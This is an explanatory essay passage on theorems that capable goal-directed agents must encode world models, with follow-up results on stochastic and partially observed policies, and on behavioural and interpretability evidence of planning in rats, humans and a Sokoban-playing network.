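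Hidden help, like that given to Shieber's relay program, can also lead an observer to apply a bound to the wrong system. If a person who remembers the symbol radios it to the robot, an observer who does not know about the link would credit the robot with the person's 3 bits. Every bound of this kind depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary and on knowing everything that crosses it.

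The Touchette–Lloyd inequality guarantees that a controller's actions carry information about the state, but not that the controller measured that state. In a place where every night is cold, a heater on a timer reduces the variation in room temperature without a thermometer. Its actions carry information about the outside temperature because both depend on the time of day.

### Thermostats

A commenter on Harwood's post objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room "without modelling or learning anything", and that low entropy does not determine which temperature the room should settle at. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model that he studies for its connection with optimisation, and that a narrow spread of outcomes is often necessary for reaching a goal but never sufficient. Few people would want a thermostat that leaves a room anywhere between −25°C and 75°C, even if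 it achieves an average of 25°C.

Conant and Ashby considered devices that respond to an error only after it occurs, as a thermostat does. They called this method primitive because some variation must always remain for the device to detect. A cow regulates its temperature better than this, because nerves in its skin respond to a stream of ice-cold air by setting off extra heating before its blood has cooled at all.

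Even so, a device much like a thermostat can meet the Touchette–Lloyd bound exactly. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in an 8-degree range around the target, and a sensor reports which one-degree band it is in. The controller only has to subtract the target from the middle of that band and shift the temperature back by the difference. The temperature then lies within a one-degree range, so the controller has removed log₂ 8 = 3 bits of entropy. The sensor supplied exactly 3 bits, so no controller could use the information more efficiently.

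No system can use less information or memory than the bounds require, but things much simpler than agents also use information and memory.

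## What success at many goals guarantees about a world model

A controller can meet the bounds on information and memory by tracking the state of its environment, without knowing how the environment would respond to each possible action. A world model contains that further information. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require a world model, because a system can keep sensing the world directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain the information in a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. An observer who can set the goals can extract this information from the policy's choices alone.

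### Goals made of ordered sub-goals

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. When a policy takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, P_ss′(a). Anyone who has all these probabilities can simulate the environment, so Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of them with a limited error. The policy always sees the current state. It can also get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where a mistake is permanent, such as a workshop where a robot can break beyond repair.

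The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of them. Some goals can be met in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each repair step is to fail.

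The policy receives the goal as an input, along with the history so far, and picks its actions without using chance. It does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best possible chance of success),

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this policy must achieve it at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the policy works inside, how it was trained or whether its preferences are consistent.

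### Reading a probability from the policy's choices

Suppose that a robot can press a button, and that each press lights a lamp with a probability p that the observer does not know. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then press the button ten times and have the lamp light at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then press the button ten times and have the lamp light more than k times.

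The robot may have to return to the button between presses, but it has no deadline and can reach the button from anywhere, so a good enough policy always gets there. Its chance of success then depends only on the lamp. Its first action, raising its left or right arm, commits it to one of the two alternatives. If X is the number of times the lamp lights, the robot's best chance of success is P(X ≤ k) after raising its left arm and P(X > k) after raising its right.

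The observer now repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. For small k, the lamp will probably light more than k times, so the robot should raise its right arm. At k = 10 it must raise its left, because the lamp cannot light more than ten times. Somewhere in between, the robot has to switch. If p is 0.3, the choices around the switch are:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | First action if δ is 0.1 | First action if δ is 0.5 |
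|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

Let k* be the first value at which the robot raises its left arm, and N the number of presses. The observer's estimate of p is k*/N. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. With a failure rate of 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

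The observer needs to see only the robot's first action each time. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. With 50 trials per goal, a search that halves the range of k with each question needs about six questions per probability, or about 12,000 in total.

The size of the error follows from the two choices on either side of the switch:

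1. At k*, the robot chose "at most k*". One step earlier it chose "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*".
2. Each choice must have had at least 1 − δ times the chance of its alternative. So X has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being at most k*, and at least the same probability of being k* or more.
3. When δ is 0, this probability is one half, and k* is a median of X. When δ is larger, k* can be further out.
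4. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality limits how far a variable can stray from its average with a given probability. Here it gives |k* − Np| ≤ √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)).
5. Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate. Each trial uses two sub-goals (get to the button and press it, then have the lamp respond as required) and the first action uses one more, so n = 2N + 1.

Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, the result is

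|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

### How accurate the recovered model is

For an outcome that occurs half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | Trials | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

Making the goals about 100 times as deep reduces the error tenfold. The failure rate matters less than one might expect, since at the greater depth even a policy that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success reveals the probability to within 0.022. With thousands of trials, one of the two alternatives is almost certain to fail unless k is very close to the expected count, so even a poor policy has to choose the other. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate for policies with a small failure rate δ and a large goal depth n, where the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus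 1/n.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, then with 50 trials and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The outcome has a 95% chance of not occurring in 50 trials, so a policy can treat it as impossible and still make the right choice for every k.

A lookup table can satisfy the theorem too. Suppose a table lists the robot's first action for each k, starting from 0, as right, right, right, left, left and so on. The point where the entries change gives an estimate of p, so the table contains that part of a world model in the theorem's sense. But the table does not simulate anything, so the lower bound on agent structure stays at zero.

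Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and leave open whether it uses the model to plan. Adlam and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem allows when they cite it as a sign that a neural network trained on data from a structured environment must be "employing a causal world-model".

### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random wandering, 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then queried each agent with goals of various depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

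The average error fell as the agents gained experience. With goals of depth 50, it was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but for the most experienced agents it was 0.031 at both depth 200 and depth 600. This is probably because the agents' own knowledge was imperfect, and deeper goals cannot recover knowledge that an agent lacks.

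Every group of agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, at every depth. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, since its condition has to hold for the worst goal. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. Richens and colleagues compared agents by the greatest goal depth n they could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04, and found that the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet its condition.

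This is good evidence that the method tolerates some incompetence. But these agents had explicit world models and planned with them, so the result isn't evidence that systems trained without a world model acquire one. Some errors may also be larger than the averages suggest, because at least three quarters of the 2,000 probabilities were zero, and an agent that treats every transition it has never seen as impossible gets those right by default.

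### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

The error bound is useless for goals of depth 1, since n − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better in this case. If a policy pursues only outcomes that must occur at the very next step, even perfect choices on every such goal put no limit on any single probability.

Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 90% of the time and pulling a lever lights it 20% of the time. The best policy for lighting the lamp immediately is to press the button. From this, an observer can infer that the button is at least as likely to work as the lever. But the same choice would be optimal if both worked 90% of the time, or both 1% of the time. The general proof uses the same idea. Every policy is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

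The ticket on a coin landing heads revealed more because the chance of heads could be compared with the ticket's price. In the lamp goals, k serves the same purpose as the price, whereas an immediate goal only compares one action with another.

A constant response, such as always pressing the button, as the regulator did, can be optimal for a single immediate task but not for the whole series of lamp goals, because the right first action changes with k.

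### Policies that use chance

Richens and colleagues assumed that the policy never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A policy that uses chance can hedge. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide which arm to raise, and then does its best with the alternative it has picked. Its chance of success is

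½ P(X ≤ k) + ½ P(X > k) = ½,

whatever p and k are. The best possible chance is never more than 1, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never more than one half. It meets that standard without any information about the lamp, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that never uses chance cannot hedge in this way, which is why the original theorem still works at δ = 0.9.

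Below one half, the policy must favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference between them is large enough. The observer looks for the largest k at which the robot is at least as likely to raise its right arm as its left. With N trials, the error of the resulting estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.12 with 50 trials and 0.0093 with 5,000, compared with 0.075 and 0.0075 for a deterministic policy. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. The observer must also restart the policy and repeat each question many times, because a single first action no longer settles which alternative the policy favours.

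### Policies that cannot see the true state

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the policy receives only observations, which may reveal little or nothing about the true state. At first, it is hard to see why a policy would have to know the probabilities of moving between states that all look the same to it.

The lamp goals require little after the first action. A robot that cannot tell where it is can move at random and, with no deadline, will eventually reach the button and press it as many times as the goal requires. Its best chance of success is therefore the same as that of a robot that sees everything. The robot needs knowledge only to choose which arm to raise, and that choice still requires information about p.

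Cifuentes points out that this relies on two features of the goals. First, the goals refer to true states, so the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If they referred to observations instead, a policy in a world where everything looks alike could be perfect without any information about the transitions. Second, the goals carry no penalty for delay. Such a penalty would count against random wandering, and Cifuentes says this might make the result false, though he does not prove it. The proof by Richens and colleagues also depends on unlimited time, since it assumes the policy can always get back to the button.

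*What Capable Agents Must Know* describes what a policy must know when success depends on observations. The policy bets on whether a series of actions will lead to certain observations. Even if it always bets correctly, simple bets for or against an event don't show that it knows the event's probability. The paper constructs two environments in which an event has different probabilities, both above one half, and every correct bet is the same in both.

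An observer can recover the probabilities by offering the policy a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the observer uses K lotteries with evenly spaced chances, and the policy's average failure rate on these choices is δ̄, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For a perfect policy, ten lotteries limit the root-mean-square error to 0.05. With one lottery the limit is 0.5, which an observer could match by always guessing one half.

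The recovered model predicts what the policy will observe. It need not match the environment's hidden workings, because different hidden workings can produce the same observations. The two results do not conflict, because there is nothing to predict in Cifuentes's world, where everything looks alike.

### Goals with only two alternatives

The lamp goals are simple to describe in English but very long when written out as lists of sub-goals. "At most k times" covers every sequence of presses in which the lamp lights k times or fewer. With 50 presses, the two sides of the goal together contain 2^50 sequences, or about a quadrillion.

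Cifuentes shows that an observer can bound p, the chance of success, using goals with just two sequences, either r successes in a row or m failures in a row. The best policy chooses the more likely sequence, which depends on whether pʳ or (1 − p)ᵐ is larger. Suppose p is 0.3 and the observer keeps r at 1. The chance of three failures is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the policy chooses three failures over one success. The chance of four failures is about 0.24, so it then chooses the single success. These two choices show that p is at most (1 − p)³ and at least (1 − p)⁴, so it lies between about 0.276 and 0.318.

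Longer sequences narrow the range further. For deterministic policies, the error shrinks as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound. This extends the theorem to less capable policies, because they need to succeed at far fewer kinds of goal. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment, but without as strong a guarantee.

Shorter goals make it harder for an observer to check that the policy succeeds. If p is 0.3, the chance of 50 successes in a row is about 7 × 10^−27, so nobody would ever see even the best possible policy achieve that alternative. In the original lamp goals, one alternative always has at least an even chance.

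### Policies that know only part of their environment

Real policies tend to do well on some goals and very badly on others. The condition that Richens and colleagues impose must hold for every goal, so doing badly enough on a single goal violates it. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the condition unrealistic. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that chooses actions from only the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound with depth. If a policy's chance of success at each of 500 sub-goals were 99% of the best possible, its chance of achieving them all would be less than 1% of the best possible.

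This makes it doubtful that one failure rate can stay fixed while depth grows without limit, as the most precise guarantees require. It does not refute the theorem, because the original proof uses only a small set of goals for each probability, and the goal on which the policy fails may not be among them.

One response is to require success on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that a low average failure rate over the lamp goals implies a low average error in the recovered world model, even for randomised policies. This helps explain why the experiment worked. But the bound on this error includes a term that does not shrink as the number of trials grows and is always larger than the average failure rate. If that rate is 0.04, the bound stays above 0.04 however many trials there are. A policy could also be completely wrong about a few transitions and still have a good average.

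Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. Their goals compare neighbouring counts, such as exactly r successes against exactly r + 1. For a certified transition, with N trials and δ below one half, they give the bound

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is about 0.044 for 50 trials, better than the original theorem's 0.075. For 5,000 trials it is 0.031, worse than the original 0.0075. Neighbouring counts near the middle of the range are almost equally likely, so a slightly suboptimal policy can choose either without much loss, and more trials do not help. The new bound is therefore most useful for moderate depths and very small failure rates.

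In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions they had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification. The agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When told to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops. Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion about what an agent knows of an uncertified transition, since the agent may have failed because of bad planning.

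### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An observer could also keep the goal fixed and change the environment. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about this case in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Richens and colleagues describe it as showing that a system that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

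A causal model can contain more than the transition probabilities. Suppose each state consists of the air pressure and the reading on a barometer, which always agree. A policy that pursues goals in this environment only needs information about how its actions affect the pair. It does not need information about whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, because both give the same transition probabilities. The difference matters once someone sets the needle by hand. A policy that copes with this change must have information about which causes the other. The medical system that chose between two treatments had the same kind of ambiguity.

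Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a single environment. An observer who can vary only the goals should therefore expect to recover less of the system's world model.

Neither theorem guarantees knowledge of what would have happened in a particular case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that knowing the transition probabilities isn't enough for this. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half, or each might cure the patients the other doesn't. The success rates are the same either way, so even a perfect model of the transition probabilities isn't enough to determine whether a patient who died after one treatment would have survived with the other.

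### What the observer must already know

An observer can use the goal-based results only if they can give the policy goals and know how it interprets them. This rules out many systems, including the planner that bets on a biased coin and a thermostat, neither of which has a goal input. The observer must also be free to choose the goals, because a record of the policy's past behaviour is unlikely to include a switch between two carefully matched alternatives.

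The hardest requirement is knowing the failure rate. An observer can always compute a number from a robot's first actions, even if the robot raises its arms for no reason, but that number estimates p only if the robot is good enough at the goals. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy does badly in the real environment, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would count as competent. An observer who merely assumed competence could therefore recover the wrong world model.

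A policy can also be consistent with a world model that is false. Richens and colleagues show that if a policy does well by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This helps an observer learn what a system takes its environment to be like. But the observer must assume that the system has a world model and acts on it, which is part of what the original theorem was meant to prove.

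The failure rate compares the policy's chance of success with the best possible chance, which depends on the environment. If a robot achieves a goal 54% of the time, its failure rate is 0.1 if the best possible chance is 60%, and 0.4 if it is 90%. To calculate the best possible chance for a lamp goal, the observer needs p, which is the number the procedure is supposed to recover. The certification method has the same requirement, and Lu and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities from a simulator, past data or separate experiments.

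This problem can be partly avoided because no chance of success exceeds 1. A robot that succeeds 54% of the time must therefore have a failure rate of at most 0.46, whatever p is, which is low enough for the theorem to apply if the robot's policy does not use chance. But the observer has to watch many attempts, each with dozens of presses, to measure the 54%, and could estimate p just by counting how often the lamp lights. The procedure is therefore of little use for learning about the lamp, though it does show that the robot has the information as well.

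Richens and colleagues hope their theorem will help supervisors extract world models from AI systems that understand an environment better than the supervisors do. The failure rate is hardest to establish for these systems, because supervisors who can't model the environment can't calculate the best possible success rate. If they also can't safely let the system attempt the goals, they can't measure its actual success rate either.

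## Whether the stored information is used for planning

A policy that succeeds at the lamp goals must contain information about how often the lamp lights, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues leaves open whether the policy uses that information to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, makes a similar point about the earlier theorem on causal models, which does not show whether or how a system represents the model internally.

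### A list that meets the theorem's condition

A table that gives the best action for every history and goal has a failure rate of zero, so it meets the theorem's condition without planning when it acts. Such a table would be far too large to build, but the proof uses only a small fraction of the goals, and a system that handles just those can be small enough to meet a limit on size. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities. If each goal involves 50 trials, k ranges from 0 to 50, which gives 51 goals per probability and 102,000 in total. One bit is enough to store the first action for each goal, so the whole list takes about 13 kilobytes.

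After its first action, the system only has to keep returning to the right state and repeating the right action. A second list can give it an action for each pair of current and target states, which adds 400 entries for the 20 states. The goals have no deadline, so any route that eventually reaches the target state is good enough.

The first list can be even shorter. For each probability, the entries are "right" for small values of k and "left" from some value k* onwards, so the system can store just k* and compare it with k. This takes 6 bits per probability, or 12,000 bits in total. Dividing k* by 50 gives the observer's estimate of the probability, so the system now stores something very close to an explicit world model. It still doesn't plan, because it only checks whether one number is smaller than another. Making the list more compact has therefore produced a world model but no planner,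 which counts against the view that compact, successful systems must be built like agents.

This system would fail at most other goals, such as choosing the more reliable of two long repair procedures. Success at a wider variety of goals would therefore rule it out and make a planner more likely, but would not rule out every system that works without planning.

### Finding a model or building one

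The observer carries out many of the steps in recovering a world model, including choosing the goals and calculating the probabilities. The number 0.3 appears nowhere in the list of 102,000 first actions, so one might suspect that the procedure builds the model instead of finding it.

The policy is nevertheless the procedure's only source of information about the environment. If the lamp lit 80% of the time instead of 30%, a competent robot would switch at a larger k, and the same procedure would give a larger estimate. So the procedure seems to find the information in the policy and build the model from it. Similarly, a surveyor could use a table of distances between towns to draw a map, but someone who looks up a distance in the table does not use a map.

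Researchers who look inside a neural network often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature of the environment from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that the trainer supplies the correct answers, which makes it unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. Their own procedure needs no such answers, but it is designed to recover how the environment actually works, which may differ from whatever model the system uses to choose its actions. If the system has a good model but plans badly with it, the procedure may also miss knowledge that a probe would find.

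### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists have long tried to distinguish planning from habit by changing an animal's circumstances and seeing whether it adjusts at once. They call a strategy model-based if it uses a model to predict the outcomes of actions, and model-free if it relies only on how well each action has worked in the past.

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. The rats pressed less afterwards, even though the lever delivered no food during the test. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a common version with two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenter devalues one flavour away from the levers, then lets the rat choose which lever to press. A rat that predicts which pellet each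 lever brings should avoid the lever for the devalued flavour, while a rat that has only learned that pressing either lever was rewarding should press them equally.

The experimenter withholds food during the test so that the rat cannot learn by trial and error that one lever now leads to something unpleasant. The second lever controls for the possibility that the rat has simply become less hungry or less active. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a further control, in which every rat eats both foods and receives both a drug that causes illness and a harmless injection, and only the pairing of food and drug differs. Illness alone therefore cannot explain a preference for one lever.

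Akam and colleagues summarise this research as showing that rats' lever-pressing is at first sensitive to devaluation but can become insensitive after long training. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a clear case of insensitivity. Rats that had become ill after eating sucrose pellets ate fewer pellets, yet they pressed the levers about as much as healthy rats when the levers delivered no food. When the levers delivered pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others. They had already learned that the pellets were bad, but this information did not affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

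A drop in pressing is harder to interpret, because a rat could press less without working through the consequences of each action. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* considers a system that stores a successor representation, which is a record of how often each outcome has followed each action. Suppose pressing the left lever has led to a sucrose pellet nine times in ten. The system stores 0.9 for that lever and multiplies it by the pellet's current value to get the lever's value. If the pellet's value falls from 1 to 0, the lever's value immediately falls from 0.9 to 0.

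Such a system is a borderline planner, since it compares predicted outcomes but looks up its predictions instead of working them out. A different test, in which a rat finds the corridor to the food blocked, could reveal this difference. A planner can immediately work out that the lever is now useless, while a system that stores only the overall frequency of pellets would have to press the lever again and learn from the result.

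After damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, rats no longer adjust their preferences when a food loses its value. After damage to a neighbouring part, they keep adjusting them even after long training. Many researchers have taken this as evidence for separate planning and habit systems. *Predictive representations* suggests instead that the first part might hold values based on a successor representation, in which case neither part would need to simulate the future. Knowing which part of the brain a behaviour depends on is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm that part carries out.

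### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives an experimenter one informative change per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that gives one on almost every trial. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state a 70% of the time and state b 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person makes a second choice that may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so there is always something to learn.

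Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose someone values both states at 0.5, chooses A, reaches b by chance and wins. The win raises their estimate for b to 0.6. A planner then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, and so tends to switch to B. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded would choose A again.

Seventeen people completed 201 trials each. On average, they were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to a win, as simple reinforcement predicts. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Chance would produce a dependence this strong in fewer than one in 20,000 experiments. The planning pattern was clear in ten of the seventeen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight on planning was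 39%.

Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the lower striatum, which researchers had associated with simple reinforcement, reflected both kinds of value, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices also did. This correlation is evidence that both measurements track something real. However, the study described the choices and the brain activity in terms of the same two strategies, so a third strategy with similar predictions could fit both.

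### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that such strategies exist. They mostly used a simplified task with one action in each second state, where common transitions occur 80% of the time. One second state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The simplification makes planning more worthwhile, which matters for experiments with animals.

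It also introduced an error into the usual analysis, which made a program that used only simple reinforcement and ignored transitions appear to plan. When the program strongly favoured one option, that option was usually the better one. Wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones mostly follow the better choice, so on those trials the program already had a strong preference and would probably have repeated its choice whatever happened. The program no longer appeared to plan when the analysis also accounted for whether each choice had been the better one.

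A different program passed even the corrected analysis. It learned four fixed habits: choose A after a win in a or a loss in b, and choose B after a win in b or a loss in a. If the last choice was A, the strategies lead to the following tendencies:

| Last trial | Simple reinforcement | Planner | Four habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a and won | repeat A | repeat A | repeat A |
| Reached b and won | repeat A | switch to B | switch to B |
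| Reached a and lost | switch to B | switch to B | switch to B |
| Reached b and lost | switch to B | repeat A | repeat A |

The four habits work because a win in state a suggests that a is currently the better state, and choosing A usually leads to a. The program never predicts where its choice will lead. An observer can still distinguish it from a planner by checking whether trials before the last one affect its choices, because a planner's choices depend on many earlier trials while the habits depend only on the last one.

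Akam and colleagues then built a program that does use many earlier trials. It estimates which state is currently better and has one habit for each possibility. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked much the same even over many trials. Detailed statistical fits could still separate the two programs, because the strategy that had produced each set of simulated choices was also the one that fitted it best. However, this method can only pick the best of the strategies the researcher has thought to include.

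A system's win rate does not establish whether it plans, either. On the original task, the planner won 55.7% of the time and simple reinforcement 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage for planning on that task. On the simplified task, the planner won 64.9% of the time and simple reinforcement 59.4%.

None of this shows that the people in the original experiment relied on habits. Akam and colleagues think the evidence is strong that people plan in this task when they have been told its structure, and are more concerned about animals with long training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a variant in which people first learned where each choice led and only then heard what each destination was worth. Earlier rewards could not explain their first choices, though a successor representation might.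 The influence of planning declined quickly as they gained experience.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced a change to the environment that makes the four habits fail. Occasionally, the common and rare transitions swap, so that A now usually leads to b. Winning in a then becomes a reason to choose B. Anyone who keeps the old habits will choose wrongly, but a planner that has noticed the swap can adjust.

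How much a successful adjustment should raise an observer's confidence in planning depends on the alternative. Suppose a planner would adjust successfully 90% of the time, and a system with the four habits 10% of the time. A successful adjustment multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by nine. But another system could keep track of which transitions are currently common and hold a separate set of four habits for each case. It would adjust successfully about as often as the planner, so a success would barely change the odds between those two. Each well-chosen change of environment can rule out some alternatives, but others remain until someone examines how the system works.

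### A network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can examine an artificial network much more thoroughly than an animal's brain, and they have done so with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the network by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network had three layers with internal memory and ran through them three times before each move. The researchers took what they called a behaviourist approach. They questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and looked for three signs of planning in behaviour: coping with new situations, learning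 from little data and making use of extra computing time.

The network had all three to some degree. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. With seven boxes instead of four, its success fell by only 3.5%. When it was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. When Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, to give it extra time, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty.

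The high success rate is weak evidence of planning, since a more ordinary network without memory between moves solved 96% of the levels. The benefit from waiting is better evidence, because a system that reacts to each position with a fixed rule gains nothing from more time on the same position. But a network that gradually refines a set of rules of thumb might also gain from more time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) retrained the network and found that the benefit appeared within 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium ones without a pause.

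### Looking inside the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a network of the same design. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The network's memory has the same layout as the grid, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to predict two things from a single square's numbers: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". To check that the probes were not computing the answers themselves, the researchers trained other probes on the visible board alone. These did far worse than the probes trained on the network's memory.

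When the probes' outputs were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at the same time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted what it would later do with steadily increasing accuracy.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. In its memory, they marked the squares of the short route as "never" and marked only the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. They did this on 200 levels where the player had two routes and on another 200 where a box did. As a comparison, they made changes of the same size in random directions. The table gives the percentage of attempts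 in which the network solved the level by the long route:

| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These results are strong evidence that the network acts on the paths in its memory. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. The benefit from extra thinking time also appeared during training as the paths became readable, which links the earlier behavioural sign to this mechanism.

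The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the network began a short route, dropped it when it proved impossible and found a longer one. Bush and colleagues also accept any method of predicting consequences, whether or not the network has a separate world model. A reader who requires an explicit comparison of outcomes might therefore want to know more about how the network drops a bad route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further into the mechanism, identifying both the parts of the network's memory that represent paths and the learned filters that extend them.

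Examining the network's internals supported what Guez and colleagues had inferred from its behaviour. The behaviour was some evidence of planning, but the probes and interventions were needed to show that the network stores a plan and follows it.

### Taxi routes and missing maps

A system can also perform well without an accurate model to plan with. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) studied networks trained to predict the next turn in taxi routes. The networks could produce convincing routes between places that were never paired in their training data, but the street map implied by their predictions was incoherent.

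The researchers based their test on the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two routes end at the same junction, anything that can follow one can follow the other, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. One network scored 100% when the continuations were a single turn long but 50% when they were longer, so an observer who checked only the next turn would have missed the problem.

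Another test forces the network off its chosen course. The paper applied it to taxi routes and to the board game Othello. In Othello, the researchers replaced the network's predicted move with another legal one. A network trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. An observer who had seen only ordinary play might have credited both with a model of the board.

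A system that plans with an accurate map can plan a new route from wherever a detour leaves it, so failure after a detour is good evidence that the system either lacks an accurate map or doesn't plan with it. Such failure is weaker evidence against planning itself, because a planner with a bad map would fail too.

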